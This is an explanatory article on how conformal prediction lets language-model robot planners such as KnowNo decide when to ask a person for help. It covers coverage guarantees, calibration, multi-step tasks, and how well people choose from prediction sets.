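# Conformal prediction guarantees for robot planners under perturbed inputs

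## How does a robot planner use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person?

A language-model planner is a language model that chooses a robot's next step from an instruction and a description of the scene. Because the model has learned everyday knowledge from text, a person can give the robot an order in ordinary words. Early planners worked mostly in text-only environments. *RoboAgent* (2026) reports in its survey of the field that planning from camera images has since become common.

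Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's scores to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. It predates today's language models and doesn't depend on how they work. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) combined the two in a system called KnowNo. By their account, it was the first use of conformal prediction in language-based planning. KnowNo gives the robot a rule for when to act and when to ask a person, and the user chooses how often the robot may fail.

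In their opening example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, because the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. But language models often produce plausible wrong answers with high confidence, so a planner that follows the model's first choice may choose the metal bowl without asking.

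Ren and colleagues point out that earlier planners either never asked for help or asked only because of extensive prompt engineering, and that neither approach tied the questions to a particular success rate. A robot that asked about everything would rarely go wrong, but nobody would want it. KnowNo is therefore designed to ask for enough help to reach the success rate the user has set, and as little beyond that as possible.

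### From an instruction to five scored options

KnowNo first writes a prompt containing the objects that the robot's detector has found, the person's instruction, and a few examples of possible next steps in other scenes. From this prompt, the language model generates four candidate steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and letters the five in random order to reduce any bias towards particular letters. It then gives the model the lettered list in a second prompt, with a request to choose the correct letter. KnowNo takes the probability the model assigns to each letter, rather than the reply itself, scales the five probabilities to add up to one, and uses them as the model's confidences.

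The multiple-choice format is useful because the probability a language model assigns to a whole sentence is a poor measure of its confidence in a plan. That probability is a product with one factor for every token (a word or piece of a word), so long sentences come out less probable merely because they are long. One plan can also be worded in many ways. For example, a description of putting a sponge away in a closed drawer can mention opening the drawer first or last. The two wordings split the probability between them, even if the model gives nearly all of it to that one action. Using single letters avoids both problems. When Ren and colleagues tried scoring whole sentences, the robot asked for help more often.

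The fifth option, "an option not listed here", is included because the four candidates can be poor. In one published prompt, the kitchen has a top drawer and a middle drawer, but one candidate is to put the Coke in the bottom drawer. The fifth option is correct whenever all four candidates are wrong, so the list always contains a correct answer.

KnowNo then forms a prediction set from every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot presents the set to a person, who picks the correct option or, if the set doesn't contain it, halts the robot. If the correct option is "not listed", the person supplies the action.

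The robot can phrase its question naturally. For example, if it is sorting food by a person's tastes and its prediction set contains "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate", it can ask, "Do you like peanut butter or not?" How to word such questions well is a separate research problem, which *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses for robots that search for objects.

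### Setting the threshold

The model's confidences are often too inaccurate for the planner to rank the options and add them to the set until their confidences sum to, say, 85 per cent. That method works only if the confidences match how often the options are right, so that options with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies, observe that the raw probabilities are often off, particularly after the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

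KnowNo instead measures how much confidence the model usually gives to correct answers. It does this with a calibration set, which somebody assembles before deployment. Each example in the set contains a scenario, five options and a label for the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-decision tasks.

Write f(x, y) for the model's confidence in option y given context x. Calibration case i, with context xᵢ and correct option yᵢ, receives the nonconformity score

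κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ).

The score is high when the model has little confidence in the correct option. Confidence in the wrong options affects the score only by leaving less for the correct one. If several options are acceptable (the person wants a cola, and there is both a Coke and a Pepsi), Ren and colleagues calculate the score from the acceptable option with the highest confidence.

Next the user picks a target error rate ε, the share of misses they are prepared to accept. With N calibration cases, the software sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

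k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q̂. In a new scene with context x, the prediction set is

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains a correct option, and the target is 1 − ε. The method is not specific to robots; *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents the same score and rank for a program that labels photographs. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the planner's language model, still builds its prediction sets with the KnowNo procedure.

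Statisticians call this version split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration data separate from the data used to train the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model usually does better on examples it has already seen, so scores from those examples would be too low and the resulting sets too small. A planner's prompt counts as part of the model for this purpose. An engineer who keeps rewording the prompt until the planner does well on the calibration cases has used those cases as training data and needs new ones for calibration.

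Some commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. One workaround is to ask the model to state its confidence. *CATWAY* (2026), for example, asks for the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. These stated probabilities could also be used in the formula for κ. They may be less accurate, which would affect how often the robot asks for help but not the coverage guarantee, as the proof shows.

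### A worked example

With 19 calibration cases and a target error rate of 0.15, the rank is 20 × 0.85 = 17, so the threshold q̂ is the 17th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.72, an option stays in the prediction set when its confidence is at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The table applies this threshold to two instructions, with invented confidences.

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
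|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Pick up the metal bowl | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Options at 0.28 or above** | 2 | 1 |
| **What the robot does** | asks | acts |

With the vague instruction, both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one the person means. With the precise instruction, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot goes ahead.

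With a cut-off of 0.28, at most three options can pass, because four would need a total confidence of at least 1.12, which is more than 1. None may pass if the model spreads its confidence almost evenly over the five options. KnowNo lets the robot act only when exactly one option passes, so the robot asks the person in this case too. The person finds no correct option to choose and halts the robot, which counts as a miss.

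A worse kind of miss is the wrong singleton, a prediction set whose only option is incorrect. If the 0.93 in the second column had been assigned to the metal bowl, the robot would have put metal in the microwave without asking. The procedure does not rule this out, but it limits how often the set omits the correct option. A user who chooses ε = 0.15 accepts that such omissions may occur in up to 15 per cent of cases, some of which will be wrong singletons.

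### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The correct option in the new scene has a score, although the robot cannot compute it without knowing which option is correct. Together with the 19 calibration scores, this makes 20. If the new scene is the same sort of case as the other 19, so that the order in which the 20 cases arrived makes none of them special, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. The prediction set includes the correct option whenever the new score is among the 17 smallest, which has a probability of 17 in 20, or 85 per cent.

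In symbols, let x′ be the new context, y′ its correct option and κ′ = 1 − f(x′, y′) its score. Let R be the rank of κ′ among all N + 1 scores, and assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. Then

y′ is in C(x′) ⇔ f(x′, y′) ≥ 1 − q̂ ⇔ κ′ ≤ q̂ ⇔ R ≤ k.

Only the last equivalence needs a word of explanation, since q̂ comes from the N calibration scores while R counts the new one as well. If R is at most k, fewer than k calibration scores lie below κ′, so the k-th smallest of them, which is q̂, lies above it. If R is greater than k, at least k calibration scores lie below κ′, and q̂ is one of them. Because every rank from 1 to N + 1 is equally likely,

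P(y′ is in C(x′)) = P(R ≤ k) = k / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

The final inequality holds because k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Rounding adds less than one to the rank, so coverage stays below 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1). With 400 calibration cases, coverage is less than 0.25 percentage points above 1 − ε. Tied scores can only raise coverage, which might matter for a model that outputs rounded confidence values.

The claim that every rank is equally likely assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the condition is somewhat weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. If the cases are exchangeable and the model was fixed beforehand, the scores are exchangeable too, because the same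 formula produces each of them. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) sets out this step formally and arrives at the same fraction, k/(N + 1). The proof uses the assumption only at this step, and the rest is counting.

The proof also explains the N + 1 in the formula for the rank, which counts the new case along with the N calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, the formula gives rank 18, and 18/21 is just under 86 per cent. The 17th smallest score would cover exactly 85 per cent of the calibration cases, but 17/21 is only 81 per cent.

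If the calibration set is too small, the robot asks for help every time, which makes it useless. With 19 cases and ε = 0.04, for example, the formula sets the threshold at the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set includes every option and coverage is perfect, but the robot never acts without asking.

Suppose a task involves a single decision, the person always answers the robot's questions correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The task then fails only when the prediction set misses the correct option, so coverage of 85 per cent means a success rate of at least 85 per cent. Tasks with many decisions need a further argument.

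### What the 85 per cent is an average of

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets and test cases. Coverage can therefore fall below the target for a particular calibration set or kind of test case.

A robot's owner calibrates only once, so the robot's coverage depends on which cases happen to be in that calibration set. With independent draws and no ties, the coverage from a set of 19 cases follows a Beta distribution with parameters 17 and 3. Its mean is 85 per cent, but about one calibration set in nine gives coverage below 75 per cent. More data narrows the spread, and with 400 cases the standard deviation is under two percentage points. Ren and colleagues calibrated to a slightly stricter error rate than the user's, so that 99 per cent of calibration sets would deliver the coverage the user asked for.

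The guarantee also averages over instructions. Suppose that 70 per cent of the orders a robot receives are easy and 30 per cent are hard. A planner whose sets contain the right option for all of the easy orders and half of the hard ones meets an 85 per cent coverage target. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the score KnowNo uses tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. So the guarantee does not mean that the robot has an 85 per cent chance of being right about this particular bowl and microwave.

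### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians call conformal prediction distribution-free because its proof does not assume any particular shape for the distribution of scenarios. The proof also does not require a large sample or a good model. The ranks would behave the same way whether the confidences f(x, y) came from a good planner or a random-number generator.

The size of the sets depends on the quality of the model. If the confidences were pure noise, the correct option would be no more likely to pass than any other, so at 85 per cent coverage each of the five options would pass 85 per cent of the time. The average set would then hold 4.25 options, and the robot would ask for help almost constantly.

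An overconfident model also makes the robot ask more often. If the model in the worked example had more often given high confidence to wrong answers and almost none to the right ones, and the 17th smallest score had been 0.97 instead of 0.72, the cut-off would drop from 0.28 to 0.03. The vague instruction would then leave three options in the set, and the precise one would leave two because the metal bowl's 0.04 is enough to pass, so the robot would ask both times. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was biased towards the letters D and E, the planner still met its target but asked more questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies the method to a model that takes in images as well as text, also attributes excessive asking to poor scores.

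KnowNo's first aim, achieving the chosen success rate, therefore does not depend on the quality of the model, but its second aim, asking for little help, depends on it heavily. This kind of prediction set provably has the smallest possible average size for a given coverage if the model's confidences are the true probabilities. Even then, a small average size is not quite the same as a low help rate, the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks a person, because the robot interrupts the person once whether the set contains two options or four. Ren and colleagues list minimising the interruptions as future work.

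Conformal prediction assumes little about the model, but it makes the strong assumption that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, with the same mix of rooms and objects, the same habits of phrasing, and the same object detector feeding the same prompt. The KnowNo experiments were designed to meet this assumption. For the simulated tabletop, a program drew both the calibration scenes and the test scenes at random from one list of templates, with three blocks, three bowls and a fixed stock of vague expressions such as "a few" or "next to". Nobody has such a list for a real kitchen. Ren and colleagues imagine that a robot would collect its calibration cases at home with the person it will serve, which would help for as long as the home and the person's way of talking stay the same.

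For a planner, exchangeability depends on whether next month's scenarios resemble last month's. If they do not, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 20 ranks, and the proof no longer supports the figure of 17 in 20 or provides another. In *SConU*, which presents a method for screening out cases that break the assumption, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the miss rate in that situation as unbounded. Ashby and colleagues call exchangeability a mathematical approximation for language because language is sequential. That worry is slightly misplaced for a planner, since the method treats a whole scenario as one case and the order of words within an instruction does not break the assumption.

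## What is guaranteed over a whole task, and on what assumptions?

The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as test cases, so relying on it strictly requires a fresh calibration set for every new case, as Ren and colleagues note. Because labeling 400 new scenarios each time a robot clears a table is impractical, KnowNo instead uses a dataset-conditional guarantee, which concerns the coverage of the one threshold that the robot keeps.

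### The price of calibrating once

The coverage of a threshold q̂ is the probability that a new case's score is at most q̂, which equals F(q̂) if F is the distribution function of the scores. If the scores are independent draws without ties, then F(κ) for a score κ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. So when q̂ is the k-th smallest of N calibration scores, its coverage has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of N independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k.

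KnowNo uses this fact to choose an error level for calibration, ε̂, that is stricter than the user's ε. Let δ be the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set, and let v be (N + 1)ε̂ rounded down to a whole number. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

P(y′ is in C(x′) | calibration set) ≥ B⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v),

where B⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value that a Beta variable with parameters a and b falls below with probability δ. The user wants the largest v for which the right-hand side is still at least 1 − ε.

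Ren and colleagues used N = 400 and δ = 0.01. For 85 per cent coverage, the largest v that works is 44, which gives a bound of 0.851; with v = 45 the bound drops to 0.848. The calibration error level is therefore 44/401, or about 0.11. The threshold moves from the 341st smallest score to the 357th, and average coverage rises to 357/401, or 89 per cent. Without this adjustment, the chance that the robot's only calibration set gives less than 85 per cent coverage would be nearly one in two. The looser threshold also lets more options pass, so the robot asks for help more often.

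The same calculation for other sizes of calibration set, again for 85 per cent coverage with 99 per cent confidence, shows how much a small set costs:

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Calibration error level | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 0.033 | 96.7% |
| 100 | 94 | 0.069 | 93.1% |
| 400 | 357 | 0.110 | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 877 | 0.124 | 87.6% |

With fewer than 29 cases, no finite threshold is safe enough. Even if the threshold is set at the largest score, the probability that coverage falls below 85 per cent is 0.85^N, where N is the number of cases. This is still above 1 per cent when N is 28.

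### From one decision to a whole task

A robot that sorts three items of food makes several decisions, and one mistake can spoil the task. If each step had 85 per cent coverage and the steps were independent, all five prediction sets in a five-step task would contain the correct option only 44 per cent of the time.

One fix is to allow each of the five steps an error rate of 3 per cent. The chance of at least one miss then can't exceed 15 per cent, the sum of the five rates, however the steps are related. But this sum overstates the risk when hard steps cluster in the same tasks, so the robot asks for help more often than it needs to. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier robotics work for being too conservative in this way. A more basic problem is that the steps of a task are not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two.

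KnowNo avoids both problems by treating the whole task as a single case. Each calibration example is now a sequence of contexts with the correct option at each step, and its score comes from the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct option:

κᵢ = 1 − minₜ f(xᵢᵗ, yᵢᵗ),

where t numbers the steps. If the model's confidence in the correct options of a three-step task is 0.90, 0.40 and 0.75, the task's score is 0.60. The software then finds q̂ from the N task scores exactly as before. Labelling 400 examples took about four hours for multi-step tasks.

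At run time the robot sees one context at a time and can't compute a score for the whole task. It doesn't have to, because it can apply the same threshold at every step:

Cᵗ(xᵗ) = { y : f(xᵗ, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

The lowest of several confidences is at least 1 − q̂ exactly when all of them are. So the correct sequence passes the test for the whole task exactly when the correct option is in the prediction set at every step, which happens with probability at least 1 − ε.

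This argument ranks one score per task, so the tasks must be exchangeable, but the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. For example, a confusing instruction might lower the model's confidence at every step, and the task's score would still be the lowest of those confidences.

Every context in the calibration sequences follows from correct earlier actions. The proof works through the task in order. At the first step, the context comes straight from the scenario. If the prediction set contains the correct option, the robot either carries it out or asks the person, who picks it. The second context then also follows from a correct action, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. Once a set omits the correct option, the robot may enter a situation unlike anything in the calibration data. What happens next doesn't affect the proof, because the task already counts as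 one of the permitted failures.

The guarantee limits how often tasks go wrong, but it doesn't limit how badly they go wrong. A robot that has put the wrong item in the bin might stop at the next step or make three more confident mistakes, and the user may care a good deal about which of these happens.

Longer tasks also need more help, because the threshold has to admit more options at each step to maintain the same success rate over the whole task. If the steps were independent and equally hard, 85 per cent success over five steps would require 96.8 per cent coverage at each step, and over ten steps it would require 98.4 per cent.

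### When several actions would do

If the person wants three blocks picked up in any order, several options are correct at the first step, and the choice among them changes which options are correct later. Ren and colleagues treat the valid sequences as a tree and reduce it to one branch by keeping, at each step, only the correct option in which the model has the most confidence. They then calibrate on that branch.

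The guarantee then covers only this branch, so the person's choices have to follow it too. KnowNo lists the options in order of the model's confidence and asks the person to choose the highest one that is acceptable. If the blue and green blocks are both acceptable and the person picks the green one when the blue one is higher on the list, the rest of the task no longer follows the sequence described in the proof. This requirement seems rather fragile when the person doesn't know why the order matters.

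### Robot teams and temporal-logic missions

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, apply the same scheme to teams of robots. In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions in turn, and each robot's prompt includes the choices already made. This avoids choosing among all joint actions, of which there are about 5 × 10²¹ for 15 robots with 28 possible actions each. A mission with H time steps and N robots becomes a sequence of H × N decisions. The sequence is scored by the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct decisions, and the same threshold applies to every robot.

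In simulated household missions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, S-ATLAS produced correct plans 94.6 per cent of the time for a 90 per cent target and 96.6 per cent for a 95 per cent target. The experiment used 30 new calibration sequences for each test mission, so it tested the marginal guarantee. It can't show how often plans would be correct for a team that calibrated only once. By the Beta formula, about 41 per cent of 30-sequence calibration sets would give coverage below the 90 per cent target.

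In S-ATLAS, an uncertain robot can also have the team choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because the order in the calibration sequences can vary too. That holds if the order is picked at random. But if the team keeps an order because it produced single-option sets, that selection could favour sets whose only option is wrong. The success-rate experiment did not use this feature.

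*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes HERACLEs, which divides the work differently. The user writes each sub-task in ordinary language but connects the sub-tasks with a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "not until". For example, the robot might have to deliver a pen to one location, but only after delivering an apple or a drink to another. Conventional planning software reads the formula and picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses the actions for it. The conformal guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, provided that the planning software always finds a valid order of sub-tasks when one exists.

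With Meta's Llama 2-13b model and a 90 per cent target, HERACLEs succeeded in 93.3 per cent of missions and had a help rate of 9 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for KnowNo. The difference comes mostly from giving the language model smaller problems. When Wang and colleagues merged the four sub-tasks of a four-delivery mission step by step into one, the help rate rose from 10 to 35, 50 and finally 85 per cent. However, the user does some of the robot's work by writing the formula, and the guarantee covers the formula as written, so a mission may succeed without doing what the user meant.

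### What has to be true in the kitchen

The guarantees for all three planners assume that calibration and deployment scenarios come from the same distribution. Otherwise, the ranking argument no longer supports the chosen success rate.

They also require the text in the prompt to describe the scene correctly. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the prompt mentions only one bowl, and the planner may carry out an ambiguous instruction without asking for clarification. The guarantee accounts for the detector's usual mistakes if somebody labels the calibration cases by looking at the real scenes, because those mistakes then raise the scores and the threshold allows for them. If the labeller sees only the text, coverage means that the plan suits the description, which may be wrong.

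The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the action it has chosen. Conformal prediction covers only the choice, so dropped objects and failed grasps add to the failures that ε allows. If 5 per cent of tasks fail this way, an 85 per cent guarantee falls to 80 per cent. In KnowNo's kitchen trials, which had a target of 85 per cent, the plan was right 87 per cent of the time but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest multiplying the model's confidence in an action by the estimated chance that the robot can perform it, and calibrating on the product, but HERACLEs doesn't yet do this.

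Finally, the guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly whenever the robot asks. A wrong answer can make the task fail even if the prediction set contained the right option. If the robot asks in half of all tasks and the person errs in a tenth of those, the guaranteed success rate falls by up to five more percentage points. In a task with many steps, a wrong answer also takes the robot off the correct path, so the later prediction sets lose their guarantee.

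### How well do people choose from prediction sets?

The evidence on this comes from people labelling pictures and text, where researchers know the right answer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 450 people did one of three labelling tasks with no assistance, the model's top three labels, or a conformal prediction set. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top three labels.

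Even so, accuracy was sometimes far below coverage. In one task, people chose which of ten labels best described the emotion in Reddit comments. The sets contained the right label 91.8 per cent of the time, but the people who saw them chose it only 59.1 per cent of the time. So in at least 32.7 per cent of the trials, the right label was in the set and the person chose another one.

Accuracy also fell as the sets grew, and the people in the trial did best on sets with a single option. The average of 59.1 per cent includes these easy cases, which KnowNo's users would never see because the robot just acts on that option.

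Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found the same pattern with 2,751 people who identified objects in distorted photographs. Except on the easiest pictures, people made more mistakes with larger sets even when the right label was in the set. They also did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could pick any label. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people with a free choice did worse because they gained fewer correct answers when the set lacked the right label than they lost when the set contained it.

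A robot's user should be able to halt it rather than be forced to choose an option, and KnowNo's user can. For a labeller, a wrong label is no worse than a missing one, but a robot that must act on the least bad option may do damage that halting would have prevented.

The 59.1 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic for robots. The labellers had to guess what other people thought a comment expressed, whereas a person who asks a robot for a drink knows which drink they want. The comparison is closer for factual questions, such as which bowl is safe in a microwave, because the user may not know the answer either. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how prediction sets work as an aid to people. A cautious designer would measure the user's error rate and subtract it from the guarantee, rather than assume it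 is zero.

### Whom the average can leave out

Suppose all of these assumptions hold. The success rate is still an average over tasks, and a group of tasks can do much worse. If a group makes up a share w of all cases, its coverage can be as low as

1 − ε/w

without breaking the guarantee, or zero if w is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.15, a grandmother who gives a tenth of a household's instructions could find that the prediction set never contains what she meant. The robot would still meet its target if it understood everyone else well enough. The group could equally be a way of phrasing requests, or a badly lit room.

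An 85 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases, so the robot may be right less than 85 per cent of the time when it acts without asking. If it acts alone in 40 per cent of cases and all the misses fall among them, it is right in only 62.5 per cent of those cases. Cresswell and colleagues similarly warn that average coverage may not hold for cases with large prediction sets.

Task length can produce the same effect. For example, a robot might have equal numbers of two-step and ten-step tasks, with all steps independent and equally hard. A single threshold with 85 per cent coverage overall would then cover about 95 per cent of the two-step tasks and 75 per cent of the ten-step tasks.

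Asking a person for help doesn't necessarily make up for a model's weaknesses. In a photograph-labelling task, Cresswell and colleagues found that the model was especially poor at labelling some kinds of object, including bandages and batteries. On such objects, people who saw the model's prediction sets tended to do worse than people working alone.

A designer who knows which groups matter can calibrate separately for each one, and the counting argument then holds within each group. But each group needs its own labelled cases: at least 29 for 85 per cent coverage with 99 per cent confidence, and several hundred to keep the robot from asking too often. No household could supply that many for every combination of person, phrasing and room.

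## Does the method work when deployment matches calibration?

When test and calibration scenarios came from the same source, KnowNo's success rates were close to their targets, but the robot asked for a lot of help. Ren and colleagues ran the main trials with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, on a simulated tabletop and on real robots.

Ren and colleagues simulated a robot arm moving coloured blocks and bowls, and ran 200 trials in each of three settings. The instructions were vague about what an object was ("the blue object") in one setting, how many to move ("a few blocks") in another, and where to put them ("next to the green bowl") in the third. The target success rate was 85 per cent, and KnowNo came closer to it overall than any of the five alternatives. It asked for help in 18 per cent of trials with vague descriptions, 69 per cent with vague positions and 79 per cent with vague numbers.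 Two hundred trials can reveal a large miss but not a small one, because a robot with a true success rate of 85 per cent could score 80 or 90 by chance.

The weakest alternative was to ask the language model directly which options might be correct. With vague positions, this gave a success rate of 35 per cent.

Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. The target was 75 per cent. They also tested a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, where each task involved one decision and the target was 85 per cent. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with one that adds options to the set until their combined confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Ren and colleagues had tuned that threshold in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

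| Robot and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, summed confidences | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, summed confidences | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the share of correct sorting plans, to 76 per cent, but a person had to help in 92 per cent of trials and at 58 per cent of steps. A user who has to help that often might reasonably prefer to sort the food by hand. With only 50 trials, the result is compatible with a true rate of correct plans from about 63 to 86 per cent.

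Some of the successes involved luck. In one kitchen scenario with two drawers, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the top drawer, which was the one the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The set would have been wrong if the person had meant the middle drawer.

### Why correct plans still failed

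In the kitchen, failed movements account for nearly the whole gap between correct plans and completed tasks. The robot's movements succeeded about 86 per cent of the time, so with correct plans 87 per cent of the time, it would be expected to complete about 75 per cent of tasks. In 50 sorting trials, the arm failed to carry out a chosen step only once.

The arm was reliable partly because the researchers made its job easier. They put clear tape on some of the toys, such as the doughnut and the waffle, so that the suction gripper would hold. They also kept items that the object detector confused, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, out of the same scene. These changes don't undermine the test of the planner, but the completion rate would probably be lower with ordinary groceries.

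Stricter calibration is an inefficient way to compensate for unreliable movements. If movements succeed 86 per cent of the time regardless of the plan, the robot needs a correct plan in almost 99 per cent of tasks to complete 85 per cent of them. It would then ask for help far more often, although a person's answer does not improve its grip.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* instead includes the robot's abilities in the calibration. The robot's movement policy proposes ten movement sequences, and a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, describes each outcome in words. A second such model then scores the distinct descriptions, together with the option "none of the above". If the prediction set contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person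 to correct its movements, then learns from the correction.

In this design, a correct option is a movement the robot can make, provided that the descriptions match what would happen. The researchers used 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases with a target of 85 per cent, and their preferred scoring method reached the target in simulation and in two hardware tasks. With so few cases, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and measuring it on only 40 test cases adds sampling error with a standard deviation of nearly six points. The results therefore support the approach but do not measure its coverage precisely.

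### Better scores and fewer questions

The guarantee holds for any scoring formula fixed before calibration, so a designer can look for scores that separate right options from wrong ones more clearly. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies the model's confidence in each option by a feasibility score. The simplest version is 1 if every object in the option is on the list of objects in the scene, and 0 otherwise. Another version is the probability the language model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe. This second version should lower the score for putting a metal bowl in the microwave, even if the instruction seems to allow it.

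With OpenAI's GPT-4 on KnowNo's simulated tabletop, LAP asked for help in 8.9 per cent of trials and KnowNo in 30.1 per cent, at a success rate of 60 per cent. On the kitchen tasks, the help rates were 42 per cent for LAP and 63 per cent for KnowNo, at a success rate of 70 per cent. Mullen and Manocha had no suitable robot arm, so in the kitchen trials a person lifted the chosen object into a basket on a wheeled robot.

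These figures show that LAP's scores are better, but they don't test a guarantee. Mullen and Manocha tried thresholds from almost zero to 0.7 and compared the methods at equal success rates, whereas a robot's owner has to choose the threshold before seeing the results. Calibrating on LAP's scores would restore the guarantee, and the help rate would probably still fall.

Most of these trials gave the planner an accurate list of objects. In a further 20 scenarios, the vision-language model LLaVA wrote the list from camera images, and in four of them it included objects that were not there. Checking options against the list can't catch this mistake, because the invented object is on the list. A third version of the feasibility score, which uses a separate image model to estimate how likely each object is to be present, helped screen out the invented objects. In the other scenarios, the list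 check worked better. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate with imperfect perception.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the model reason about the instruction before it scores the options, using worked examples of such reasoning retrieved from a store of similar cases. After conformal calibration, the success rate matched the target, as it did for KnowNo, but the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions about clear instructions. Its prediction sets also more often contained exactly the suitable options, and they included fewer unsafe ones. The model gave correct options more confidence, so the cut-off was higher and fewer wrong options passed.

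More reasoning doesn't always help, however. In the tests for *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, asking the model to think step by step made it see ambiguity almost everywhere, and the rate of questions approached 100 per cent with some ways of building the sets. A more structured prompt worked better. It asks the model to list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then to score the options under each meaning separately. The final confidence in option y is

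f(x, y) = Σ P(y | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction),

where the sum runs over the possible meanings. Suppose a person asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that looks only at the options tends to pick that hole with high confidence. A model that first considers that the person may be left-handed has to give some confidence to "none of the above".

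### Training the model to ask less

*CoFineLLM* changes the language model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's confidence in the correct action, but it doesn't take account of the threshold that will later decide whether the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty for wrong actions that pass the threshold. Let c = 1 − q̂ be the confidence cut-off, y the correct action and r the highest confidence given to any wrong action. The training loss is

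L = average of [ −log f(x, y) + λ · s · max(0, r − c) ],

where s is close to 1 if the correct action passes the cut-off and close to 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.28, the plastic bowl had a confidence of 0.61 and the metal bowl 0.30. If the plastic bowl is correct, the penalty before weighting is about 0.02, and training pushes the metal bowl's confidence below the cut-off. If the correct action itself falls below the cut-off, the penalty almost vanishes and training concentrates on getting the answer right.

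The cut-off depends on the model, so the software recalculates it at regular intervals during training. A strict guarantee then needs fresh calibration cases, as it does when the prompt is reworded.

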